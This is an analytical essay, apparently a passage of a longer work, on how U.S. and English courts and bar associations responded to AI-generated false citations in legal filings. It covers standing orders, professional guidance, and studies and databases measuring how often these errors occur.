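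Starr told Bloomberg Law, in *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut* (2023), that he was already drafting his order when the news of *Mata* broke, three days before he issued it. He had started because speakers at a judges' conference had warned that generative AI was biased and might produce false facts. After *Mata*, he changed the wording because he realized his draft would have let someone who used ChatGPT check the result with ChatGPT. Schwartz's screenshots show that he had done this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, the form for Starr's courtroom, extends the check beyond the existence of each case to quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis, and Castel's decision shows why that was sensible.

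Starr's reasons are less convincing than his wording. *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* (Casady, 2023) quotes them at length. Starr wrote that generative AI has many uses in law, but that legal briefing is not one of them. One reason was that the platforms "make stuff up", which was true, though he did not say how often. The other was that lawyers swear an oath and software does not, so these systems "hold no allegiance to any client". Even an error rate of zero would not answer that objection, which would apply equally to a printed index of cases. However, Starr allowed anyone who believed a platform was accurate enough for legal briefing to ask for permission and explain why, so he could at least consider evidence of reliability.

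### The orders that followed

A week after Starr, Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia issued a one-sentence order, *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in San Francisco wrote several pages on AI, which took effect in July as part of the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023). Judge Gene Pratter, Baylson's colleague, added an AI requirement to her procedures in October (on the 25th, according to EDRM's list *Judicial Orders*). She later reissued it separately as her *Standing Order Regarding Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, in the same district as Kang, followed in November. Her clause remains word for word in the court's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín* (2025).

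| Judge and date | Evidence given about AI | Technology covered | What filers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, May 30, 2023 | A general statement that the platforms invent material, are biased and take no oath | Generative AI | Certify that they will not use it for drafting, or that a person will check the results |
| Baylson, June 6, 2023 | None | "Artificial Intelligence", undefined | Disclose use "in any way"; certify that "each and every citation" is accurate |
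| Kang, July 14, 2023 | A mention of "recent developments" | Generative AI and similar text generators, but not ordinary legal research, spelling or grammar software | Label AI-drafted documents; keep records showing which text AI drafted; protect confidential information |
| Pratter, October 2023 | None | Generative AI, including in letters to the court | Disclose use; certify that every citation is "authentic and accurate" |
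| Martínez-Olguín, November 22, 2023 | None | "ChatGPT or other such tools" | Certify that the lead trial lawyer "has personally verified" the AI content; keep all prompts |

None of the five judges cited an error rate or named *Mata* in their orders. An order doesn't have to give reasons, so an empty cell in the evidence column doesn't prove that the judge had no evidence. But outside Starr's court, a lawyer arguing that a tool had become reliable enough to exempt would have no stated reasons to rebut.

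Other judges were more explicit about where their concern came from. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago, who also acted in the first weeks, cited *Mata* in an August 2023 revision and quoted the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade was concerned about lawyers typing confidential business information into a chatbot, rather than about invented cases. His order of June 8 cited a news report that Samsung had barred its staff from such tools after a leak. In November the four judges of the federal court in Hawaii wrote that courts "sometimes" receive fictitious citations produced by AI "or by human authors", which is about as close as any of these judges came to saying how often this happens. They required a declaration for any filing that came from an "unverified source", including briefs written for sale online. That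 order fits the problem better than most because it depends on whether anyone has checked the material, regardless of what produced it.

A few judges banned the technology. On June 22, the day of Castel's decision, Judge Donald Molloy in Montana admitted an out-of-state lawyer to a case but prohibited the use of AI drafting programs. In July Judge Michael Newman in Ohio barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI to prepare any filing, with an exception for search engines. He threatened violators with penalties up to dismissal of the lawsuit.

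Judges also copied from one another, so the orders were not independent assessments of AI. Judge Christopher Boyko, also in Ohio, adopted Newman's ban nearly word for word. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk copied Starr's whole text, and Starr's line about allegiance appears in orders from two bankruptcy courts, a judge in Arizona and a magistrate judge in Chicago. Copying a colleague's order is ordinary practice and saves time, but it means that ten orders may contain only three or four separate judgments about the technology, and that weak reasoning can spread as easily as sound reasoning.

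### The judges who issued nothing

By February 2024, federal judges had issued 23 standing orders on AI, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, which used the legal news service's own tracker. Several judges signed some of the orders, so they came from roughly 30 judges, about 2% of the more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges. A tracker can miss requirements that judges put into orders for a single case, as four judges in eastern Virginia did around that time, but even twice as many judges would be only about 4%.

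The standing orders alone do not show that the courts were in a panic, because they leave out the 98% of judges who issued none and so did not make the news. Inferring panic from the orders would repeat the mistake of judging chatbots by *Mata*.

Most district judges issued no standing order on AI, which is fair evidence against the view that courts as a whole overreacted. Most already had standing orders on other subjects and could have added one on AI quickly. If *Mata* had persuaded the typical judge that AI-assisted briefs needed special treatment, far more than 2% would probably have acted within nine months.

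The absence of orders from the other judges is weaker evidence that they had calibrated their trust well. Some considered an order and decided against it. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of western Texas, who had written a long review of AI in legal practice, told Bloomberg Law that some orders had an anti-technology tone and that several confused generative AI with the much wider field of AI. "If we don't fully understand what our orders really say," he said, judges probably shouldn't enter them. Others may have been waiting for their court to act, or may not have thought about chatbots at all. A judge can also distrust AI without issuing an order. The bias that Rachlinski and Wistrich found in their taxi experiments affected how judges decided individual cases, and a count of standing orders would not reveal it.

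The timing suggests that *Mata* prompted many of the judges who acted. Law360 found that more than a third of the orders dated from May through July 2023. That means at least eight came in the two months or so after the story broke, and at most 15 in the seven months after that. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* calls the case a catalyst. But Starr's account shows that a judge may use the news to improve an order the judge would have issued anyway.

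### The case against the orders

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), by the lawyer and computer science professor Maura Grossman, the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist Daniel Brown, was the main critique of the orders. They called the judges' impulse understandable but thought the orders redundant. Rule 11 already makes signers answer for their citations, and a parallel rule covers the exchange of evidence before trial. Lawyers also have ethical duties of competence, candor and confidentiality, and can lose their licenses for breaching them. They argued that if these rules and duties do not deter a lawyer from filing invented cases, another order from a single judge is unlikely to do so.

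The judges defended their orders as a way to educate lawyers. Kang told Law360 that lawyers caught with fake citations kept saying they hadn't known AI could produce them, and he wanted to remove that excuse. Pratter wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Starr said he already had a "pound of cure" in his power to sanction and would rather have the "ounce of prevention". There is some evidence that some lawyers didn't know about the risk. Chad Ruback, a Dallas appellate lawyer, told Casady that he first learned from the *Mata* coverage that chatbots hallucinate. Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that the cases "could be made up". A lawyer who doesn't know this can read a rule requiring a reasonable inquiry and still not know what to be suspicious of.

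This is a good argument for a warning, and perhaps for a certificate that makes the signer stop and think, but it does little to justify disclosure, stored prompts or a ban. Grossman, Grimm and Brown had no objection to warnings and suggested that courts post them on their websites, so the two sides were closer on the value of a reminder than the title of their article implies. In December 2023 Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois cited the article in an order that did little more than tell people using AI to follow Rule 11 and the other existing rules.

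The orders differed more on scope. Grossman, Grimm and Brown asked whether lawyers would have to disclose polishing a brief with the writing assistant Grammarly, or typing a plain-English question into Westlaw, which carried no risk of fake citations. Read literally, Baylson's order requires disclosure in both cases. He later said that he was "not banning AI", but he still treated ChatGPT's failure as a reason to ask about tools that work quite differently. Participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments generalized in a similar way about benefit algorithms. Kang's order avoids most of this problem by exempting Westlaw, Lexis and Microsoft Word by name. But those exemptions were likely to become outdated because, as the critics pointed out, software companies were about to build language models into search engines and word processors.

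The burden on lawyers is harder to assess. Grossman told Law360 that in large cases the lead trial lawyer doesn't usually check citations, so Martínez-Olguín's rule requires something that firms don't normally do. She expected that lawyers who had to save every prompt would see this as an intrusion on their confidential work and avoid AI. Grimm worried about lawyers who practice in several courts, since some districts already had two or three different orders. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, disagreed and told Bloomberg Law that lawyers are used to dealing with "a whole host of standing orders". These were all predictions, and neither side had counted the lawyers who gave up on AI or missed a requirement.

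Vaden's experience is the closest thing to data. By late November 2023, more than five months after his order, he had received no notices of AI use. He believed that lawyers were complying. If so, either lawyers appearing before him weren't drafting with AI anyway or his order had deterred them, as Grossman feared. Some may also have used AI without disclosing it. Because the absence of notices fits all three explanations, a court can't infer from it how many filings involved AI. Starr's certificate could not have supplied that number even with perfect compliance, because the standard form is a single sentence that is true whether the signer avoids AI or uses it and checks the result.

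Grossman, Grimm and Brown expected people without lawyers to rely on free general-purpose chatbots, since they can't afford the specialized tools that lawyers use. They therefore run a higher risk of filing something false, but they also have more to gain from the help, which a ban takes away. In August 2023 the federal court in eastern Missouri specifically prohibited self-represented litigants from using generative AI in their filings. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, told Law360 that such bans punish people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. He suggested that judges check these litigants' citations themselves with the research tools they already have. That would take up court time, but it would catch an invented case whether or not the litigant admitted to using AI.

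Although the critics generally argued against disclosure, they saw no problem with asking self-represented litigants whether AI had helped them, because some jurisdictions already require disclosure when a lawyer helps write a filing without appearing in the case. Pratter defended her order with the same comparison, although her order also applies to lawyers.

### The Fifth Circuit's proposed rule

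Grossman, Grimm and Brown wanted any new requirement to come from a whole court after public comment. Grimm told Bloomberg Law that when a judge "shoots out an order", nobody has had a chance to ask, "do you really need this?" The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gave people that chance on November 21, 2023, when it proposed a rule and invited comments until January 4.

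The proposal resembled Starr's certificate. Everyone filing a document would have had to certify that they had not used generative AI to draft it, or that a human had "reviewed for accuracy and approved" all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. A false certificate could have led the court to strike the document and sanction the signer. Unlike Baylson's order, the rule would have applied to people who had not used generative AI, placing a small burden on every filer to reach the few who were careless. Starr had specified how to carry out the review after reading about *Mata*, but the proposal did not.

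Some lawyers called the change unnecessary and others thought it did not go far enough, according to Law360. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt it. Several law scholars welcomed the decision and hoped other courts would follow.

This outcome fits Grimm's view that consultation weeds out unnecessary rules, but it's only one case. The comments pointed in both directions, and the first alarm had also had seven months to fade. The Eastern District of Texas, a trial court in the same circuit, offers some support. In December 2023 it amended its local rules to caution that AI may produce inaccurate content and to remind filers that they must verify it, but it did not require disclosure or a certificate. Judges acting together can still adopt a strict rule, however. Soon after the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal, the judges of the Western District of North Carolina issued a joint standing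 order that required lawyers to certify with every brief that they had not used AI to help prepare it.

Individual judges also had to decide whether to keep their 2023 orders. Starr had said that his would be useful only for a limited time, as the technology improved and lawyers became familiar with it. Fuentes withdrew his within about a year and told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that it was no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. Grossman, too, had expected fake citations to go away as lawyers learned what AI could not do. But Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reported that the problem continued in 2025 and judges were still issuing similar orders.

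## Professional guidance for lawyers, 2023 to 2026

A bar association's advice, unlike a judge's standing order, is meant for every lawyer in a state or country, including the many who never go to court. Most of the advice on AI interprets existing duties, such as competence, candor toward the court, confidentiality, supervision of staff and reasonable fees. It appeared later than the first standing orders. The California and Florida bars approved theirs about six and eight months, respectively, after the *Mata* story broke.

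### California, Florida and the American Bar Association

The State Bar of California's trustees acted first, approving practical guidance on generative AI on November 16, 2023. The bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources* describes the guidance as a "living document". Buckner (2024), in *The California State Bar's New Practical Ethical Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, goes through it duty by duty. The duty of competence allows lawyers to use AI output as a "starting point" but requires them to "critically review, validate and correct" it. The duty of candor requires them to check everything before submitting it to a court and to correct any errors they missed. Lawyers must not enter a client's confidential information into an AI system unless the system is secure and neither shares the information nor learns from it, and they can't rely on the vendor's assurances alone. Managers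 must set clear policies and train their staff. Lawyers can bill for time spent writing prompts and editing the results, but not for the time that AI saved.

The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) applies much the same duties by comparing AI to paralegals and other assistants. Lawyers must review AI's work as they would an assistant's, and can't delegate anything that needs their own judgment, such as negotiating a claim. They must verify the "accuracy and sufficiency of all research" that AI performs, whichever tool they use. The opinion recommends getting a client's consent before giving confidential information to an outside company's program, but says consent is unnecessary for an in-house system that discloses nothing to outsiders. Lawyers can charge clients for the actual cost of using AI if they explain this beforehand, but not for time spent learning the basics.

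Comparing chatbots to human assistants makes clear who is responsible, but it's a poor guide to where the mistakes will be. A partner who trusts a paralegal may read the difficult argument closely and assume that the cited cases exist, but a chatbot may invent cases. Florida's requirement to verify all research guards against that assumption.

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national body whose model rules most states have adapted, published Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It covers the same duties and adds that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. It differs from the two state bars mainly in making the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool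 on a smaller set, compared the summaries with the contracts by hand and found them accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking if the lawyer has had good experience with it. Lawyers must still review all citations and legal analysis before submitting them to a court.

The contract test lets a single lawyer estimate a tool's error rate, but only roughly if the sample is small. By the 3/n rule, a lawyer who checks 30 summaries and finds no mistakes can conclude only that the error rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 summaries without a mistake. The ABA sets no minimum sample size, and a good result on simple leases would be weak evidence of accuracy on complicated loan agreements.

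### *Ayinde* and the English professions

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors there, had both published advice on generative AI well before the best-known case, in which two sets of false citations reached the High Court in 2025.

The first came from a claim by Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man who wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five authorities that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre representing Ayinde treated the problem as minor citation errors. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that there was still "no accepted explanation" of where the cases had come from. The barrister denied using AI and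 said she had copied one of the cases from her own list.

In the second, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and an affiliate for about £89 million. His solicitor filed papers that cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. One of the nonexistent decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

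On May 12, a judge referred both cases to Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges (High Court of Justice, *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank*, 2025). The court was using its inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties (DLA Piper, 2025). The hearing on May 23 focused on whether to start proceedings for contempt of court (Kingsley Napley, *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review*, 2025).

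Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson decided *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) in the High Court on June 6. They rejected the account given by the barrister in *Ayinde*. They reasoned that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either was serious enough for contempt proceedings. They chose not to start any, partly because she was so junior and because questions remained about her supervision. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had not known that the authorities were false. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators.

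As evidence about AI, the judges appended a list of fake-citation cases from England and abroad, including the United States, Canada and Australia. They also said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research. They were probably right about the free tools then available, since researchers had already measured high error rates in them. The list alone can't establish this because it contains only failures, but it does show that the same failure happens under different legal systems.

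The judges also concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports that they sent the decision to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and asked them to consider "as a matter of urgency" what else to do. They warned that in future hearings of this kind the court would ask whether the profession's leaders had met their own responsibilities.

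Two failures prove that guidance doesn't stop everyone, but they don't show how many lawyers it does stop, because correctly checked briefs aren't referred to a senior judge. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes a similar case in Mississippi, where a junior lawyer and two supervisors had attended a course on the ethics of using AI. The junior lawyer still drafted at least 10 filings containing invented material, but this too is evidence from only one firm. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Garner thinks lawyers often ignored decades of advice to check them, and that the risk of a personal penalty is more likely to change their habits. If so, the judges were right to make leaders answerable as well as to ask for better guidance.

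The Bar Council updated its guidance in November 2025. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, began consulting on whether court rules should govern the use of AI in preparing court documents.

### California's proposed rule on candor

California is trying to move its advice on AI into the official comments that explain its Rules of Professional Conduct. The project began with a letter of August 22, 2025, in which the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider the change (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*). The court also asked for advice on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement.

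The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the first draft, which appeared in March. A new comment on candor would require lawyers to verify, whether or not AI was involved, that every authority they cite to a court exists and is accurate, and that they have not misstated it or taken it out of context. A separate comment on competence went much further and, read literally, would cover even a spell-checker's corrections. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes the comment's requirement that lawyers "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" of any technology used for a client.

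In June, after public comments, the State Bar of California's ethics committee narrowed the comment on competence. Lawyers would have to exercise professional judgment about every aspect of using AI, but would have to verify only the authorities they cite, including those they cite to clients and other parties. The State Bar left the comment on candor unchanged. A second round of public comments closed on August 6. The proposal was not yet in force in December 2026, when the State Bar's *Public Comment* page again invited responses, until January 12, 2027. Any change needs the approval of the California Supreme Court.

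The committee justified the amendments by citing the spread of AI and "continued examples" of fake material in court filings. It gave no error rate, but the comment on candor hardly needs one to justify it, because an invented case misleads a court whatever produced it, and lawyers already had to check what they cite.

The State Bar didn't need a new comment to discipline lawyers, either. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that a State Bar judge declined to refer a lawyer who allegedly used nonexistent citations drafted with AI to an alternative discipline program. A comment would mainly give lawyers notice, which can affect the penalty. In a federal appeal that the New York State Bar Association describes, the majority only reprimanded a lawyer, because the court had not previously warned the bar about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge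 thought no warning was necessary.

Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee wants similar provisions nationwide and has called for the ABA's model rules to address AI.

### Whether slower guidance is better calibrated

None of the five standing orders from 2023 compared earlier cited an error rate. Professional bodies have more time, and if they use it to find out how often AI fails, their documents should contain better evidence than the orders did.

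| Document | Evidence about AI errors | Checking required |
|---|---|---|
| California guidance, November 2023 | General warnings | Review, validate and correct output |
| Florida Opinion 24-1, January 2024 | One named case, *Mata* | Verify all research |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512, July 2024 | A measured error rate, and reports of false citations | Depends on the tool and task, but covers all citations for a court |
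| *Ayinde*, June 2025 | A list of cases from several countries | Check AI research against authoritative sources |
| California proposal, June 2026 | "Continued examples" of fake authorities | Verify every cited authority |

The ABA's figure comes from a Stanford test in which legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. That test did not exist when California and Florida wrote their first documents. Florida did seek comments, and LawSites' *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI* (2024) reports that a draft released in November 2023 drew about a dozen. But the only AI failure named in the final opinion is *Mata*. California's committee could have used the Stanford results in 2026 but still relied on examples. So a slower process lets drafters use error rates, but they don't always do so.

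Consultation improved the scope of California's proposal. The committee withdrew the duty to verify "any output" after three months, in response to comments. This is only one proposal, but it is the clearest case of the slower process of consultation correcting an overreaction.

A bar can also survey its members about their AI use, which provides part of the denominator needed to estimate how often that use leads to failures. In the Florida Bar's 2024 survey, reported in Florida Bar News' *Florida Lawyers on AI*, 80% of respondents said they did not use generative AI in their practices. The survey counts lawyers rather than filings, but judges writing standing orders in 2023 had no comparable data.

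Error rates have also influenced what courts expect lawyers to know. The New York State Bar Association describes a 2026 case in which a supervising lawyer said he didn't know how to use his firm's AI research tool. The court pointed out that a study had already reported error rates of 17% to 33%.

The ABA is the clearest example of matching the duty to the risk. California's updated guidance, which the trustees approved in May 2026, bases the duty on autonomy rather than error rate. As Mohebbi and Brewer summarize it, the more autonomous the system, the stronger the lawyer's duty to oversee it. When an agent files a document itself, no lawyer reads it first, so each error is more likely to do harm, even though the agent may well be more accurate than an older chatbot. The working group watched live demonstrations of agents before writing the guidance. It also told lawyers to reassess a system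 periodically, because updates can change how well it works.

A proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion holds that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). The proposal largely extends the bar's 2024 position on delegation, so it isn't simply a reaction to a recent failure. The limit would apply however reliable agents became, as would Starr's point that software takes no oath.

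On the whole, the professional guidance is better calibrated than the broader standing orders. It lets lawyers use AI and focuses on checking the results, without requiring routine disclosure to courts. Evidence about error rates explains little of this, since only the ABA cites any. The drafters started from duties that already applied to work by assistants, and those duties don't depend on the assistant being either reliable or hopeless. Guidance is also usually advisory, so an excessive demand does less damage than it would in an enforceable order.

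### The case against checking everything

A uniform duty to check AI output gives lawyers no credit for choosing a better tool and can cancel out the benefit of using one. If a lawyer has to read 10,000 contracts to verify a summary of them, the summary saves very little work. In *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026) supported applying existing duties to AI but asked California for targeted clarifications. GRSM, the law firm where Morris is a partner, lists "proportionate review and verification" among the submission's subjects.

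Tools differ widely. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested ten inexpensive AI models on 5,314 excerpts from court opinions, asking them to choose what a cited case had held. In 1,670 of these, Demir had replaced the correct answer with a holding from another case, so the right choice was "none". Depending on the model, 30% to 86% of those items drew a wrong holding instead. The most cautious was a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was available. The best text-writing model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed.

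Demir scores such combinations as

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If every check costs the same, a lawyer should check any answer whose chance of being wrong is above roughly 1/k. With k at 10, answers that are less than 10% likely to be wrong can go unchecked. The earlier example of the 20-dollar check corresponds to a k of 250. To skip a check there, the lawyer would need a tool that is right more than 99.6% of the time on answers of that kind, and good evidence that it is.

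Lawyers should therefore check every citation they submit to a court. Demir agrees that they must read whatever they cite, and suggests using a tool's stated probabilities to find the answers most likely to be wrong. When lawyers use AI to list ideas or do a first sort of documents, a mistake may be little worse than the effort of checking for it, so the ABA's flexible standard makes more sense than California's first draft. The right amount of checking depends heavily on k, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research.

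## How often AI produces false citations, and how often courts see them

The American Bar Association cited an error rate of 17% to 33%, which is the share of researchers' questions that legal research tools answered wrongly. A judge deciding how far to distrust AI-assisted briefs needs to know what share of those briefs contain a false citation. That share could be much higher, because one brief may draw on dozens of answers, or much lower, because a careful lawyer removes the bad ones before filing. Courts record fewer cases of false citations than there are, because some go unnoticed.

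Researchers have tested AI tools for false citations many times, and several people keep count of the court cases involving them. But hardly anyone has measured the number of false citations per filing, which is the figure that matters most for a rule about filings.

### What tests of the tools measured

The best-known early results are now mainly of historical interest. As Demir recounts, Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found rates of 17% to 33% in commercial tools that look up documents before answering, including some that their makers had marketed as free of hallucinations.

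Both figures include errors other than invented cases. One of Dahl and colleagues' tasks gave a model the reference and year of a real decision and asked for its main holding. They marked the model wrong if two of its answers were inconsistent, which is easy to check but misses mistakes the model repeats. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later compared 300 of these answers with the decisions themselves. The original labels treated 115 of the 300 as sound, but only 42 were, even though answers labeled sound were overrepresented in the sample. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it, so a tool could fail their test while citing only real cases.

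Liu and colleagues also ran the test closest to what happens in court. They collected filings in which AI had invented authorities, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT. Each version had been the default for non-paying users, so together they are a fair guide to what self-represented litigants had. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if its volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

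By that definition, about 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are minimums, because the test did not count real cases cited for something they never held.

| Test | What the AI had to do | What counted as an error | Share wrong |
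|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues, 2024 | Answer questions about court decisions | For holdings, two inconsistent answers | At least 58% of queries |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2025 | Answer legal research questions | A wrong answer, or a source that does not support it | 17% to 33% of queries |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Draft court documents | A case that does not exist, or a name that does not match the reference | 1.23% to about 25% of citations |
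| Demir, 2026 | Say what a cited case held when no option was right | Choosing any of the holdings | 30% to 86% of items |

The four rates do not form a single trend. Demir's figures cover only the items with no correct holding. On the ordinary version of the task, which always included the correct holding, Demir found that the same models picked it 67% to 88% of the time. One judge might read that AI "gets the law wrong 86% of the time" and another that it invents 1% of its citations, and both could be relying on accurate reports of good studies.

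The newest model Liu and colleagues tested dates from late 2025, so their results can't show whether models used in 2026 invent fewer cases.

### From one citation to a whole filing

A low error rate per citation can still produce a high rate per document. Eight models answering 92 prompts wrote 736 documents, so 8,000 citations works out at about 11 per document. If each citation is false with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one false one is

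1 − (1 − q)^11

If errors are independent, a document that cites 11 cases has about a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23%. The chance rises to about 53% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, and to 96% at a rate of 25%. False citations probably cluster, with several in one document and none in the next, which would lower all three figures. Newer models also cite more cases than older ones, so 11 is too low for GPT-5.1 and too high for GPT-3.5.

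These figures describe documents that nobody has checked. They also come from prompts modeled on filings that went wrong, and a typical user may ask for something easier. They are therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of AI-drafted filings with a false citation than as an estimate of it. Still, someone who files GPT-5.1's draft unread has roughly an even chance of citing a case that doesn't exist or doesn't match its reference.

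Citations have also become harder to check. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For the GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105. An experienced judge can often tell from memory when a brief misuses a famous case, but not when it misuses an obscure one.

### What gets onto the record

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. Journalists, scholars and courts use it. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, but he includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, which he calls "a judgment call". The material is usually a fake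 citation, but false quotations and misdescribed decisions also count.

A false citation therefore enters the database only if someone looks it up, the judge writes about it and at least hints that AI caused it, and the decision reaches Charlotin. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. If a lawyer spots a fake case in the other side's filing and the parties settle a week later, the database will probably never include it.

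The 50 latest decisions on Charlotin's page in late May 2026 span 11 days. The court identified an invented case or other legal authority in 40 of them, and six more involved only false quotations or misdescribed decisions. Self-represented litigants were responsible in 30 and lawyers in 20. Only six entries name the AI tool.

The total has grown quickly. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put it at more than 1,200 in early April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts. Charlotin's page showed 1,522 in late May. Demir found 2,203 on October 19, and Robert reported 2,334 on November 23.

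These totals don't show that the quarterly figures fell during 2026. In April, Charlotin told OPB that the rate was still increasing and mentioned a recent day with ten cases from ten courts, compared with a first-quarter average of about five a day. By November, the quarterly figures that Robert published had fallen from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

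The figure of 117 cases for the unfinished fourth quarter means very little, because Charlotin finds many cases weeks or months after the decision. Robert's figures imply 944 cases from before 2026. Adding the first quarter and two-thirds of the second gives about 1,690 cases decided by the end of May, but the page showed 1,522 at that time, so Charlotin must have found about 170 of them later. If those 170 all dated from April and May, the page would have shown only about 115 second-quarter cases when the quarter was two-thirds over, and the count for that quarter later reached 435. The fourth-quarter count could grow just as much.

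The third quarter is better evidence because it had been over for nearly two months. The rate at which Charlotin adds cases, whatever their date, is also better evidence. He added about 4.8 a day between late May and October 19, and about 3.7 a day over the next five weeks. These figures most likely reflect a real but modest decline. That counts against the conclusion Liu and colleagues drew earlier in 2026, from data that were still rising, that the problem would not correct itself.

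*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and it reached 100 British cases in October 2026. Researchers can also search for the wording of the warnings that Westlaw and Lexis attach to decisions that mention invented cases. But according to UNC Law Library, a librarian's automatic Westlaw alert for such cases stopped working when the company changed its wording, and Lexis was changing its own notice at about the same time. Someone relying only on that alert could have concluded that courts had stopped seeing invented cases.

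### Who appears in the database

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the American cases that Charlotin had recorded by October 9, 2025. Self-represented litigants were responsible for 160, and another 114 involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices in those 114 cases, 90% were either lawyers practicing alone (65) or firms and offices with two to 25 lawyers (51). Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Among the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, six a Westlaw product and three a Lexis product.

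These figures don't show that small firms are especially careless or that ChatGPT is the most dangerous tool. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so a large majority of the cases would come from them even if lawyers everywhere made mistakes at the same rate. Showing that small firms do worse would require comparing their 90% share of the cases with their share of AI-assisted filings. ChatGPT, similarly, may lead the list because more lawyers use it. The figures do show that paying for a specialized legal tool does not rule out the error, since a single case is enough to establish that. Demir mentions one from October 2026, in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

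Repeat offenders also distort the count, since a few people can noticeably change a total of this size. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, and courts called out one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days.

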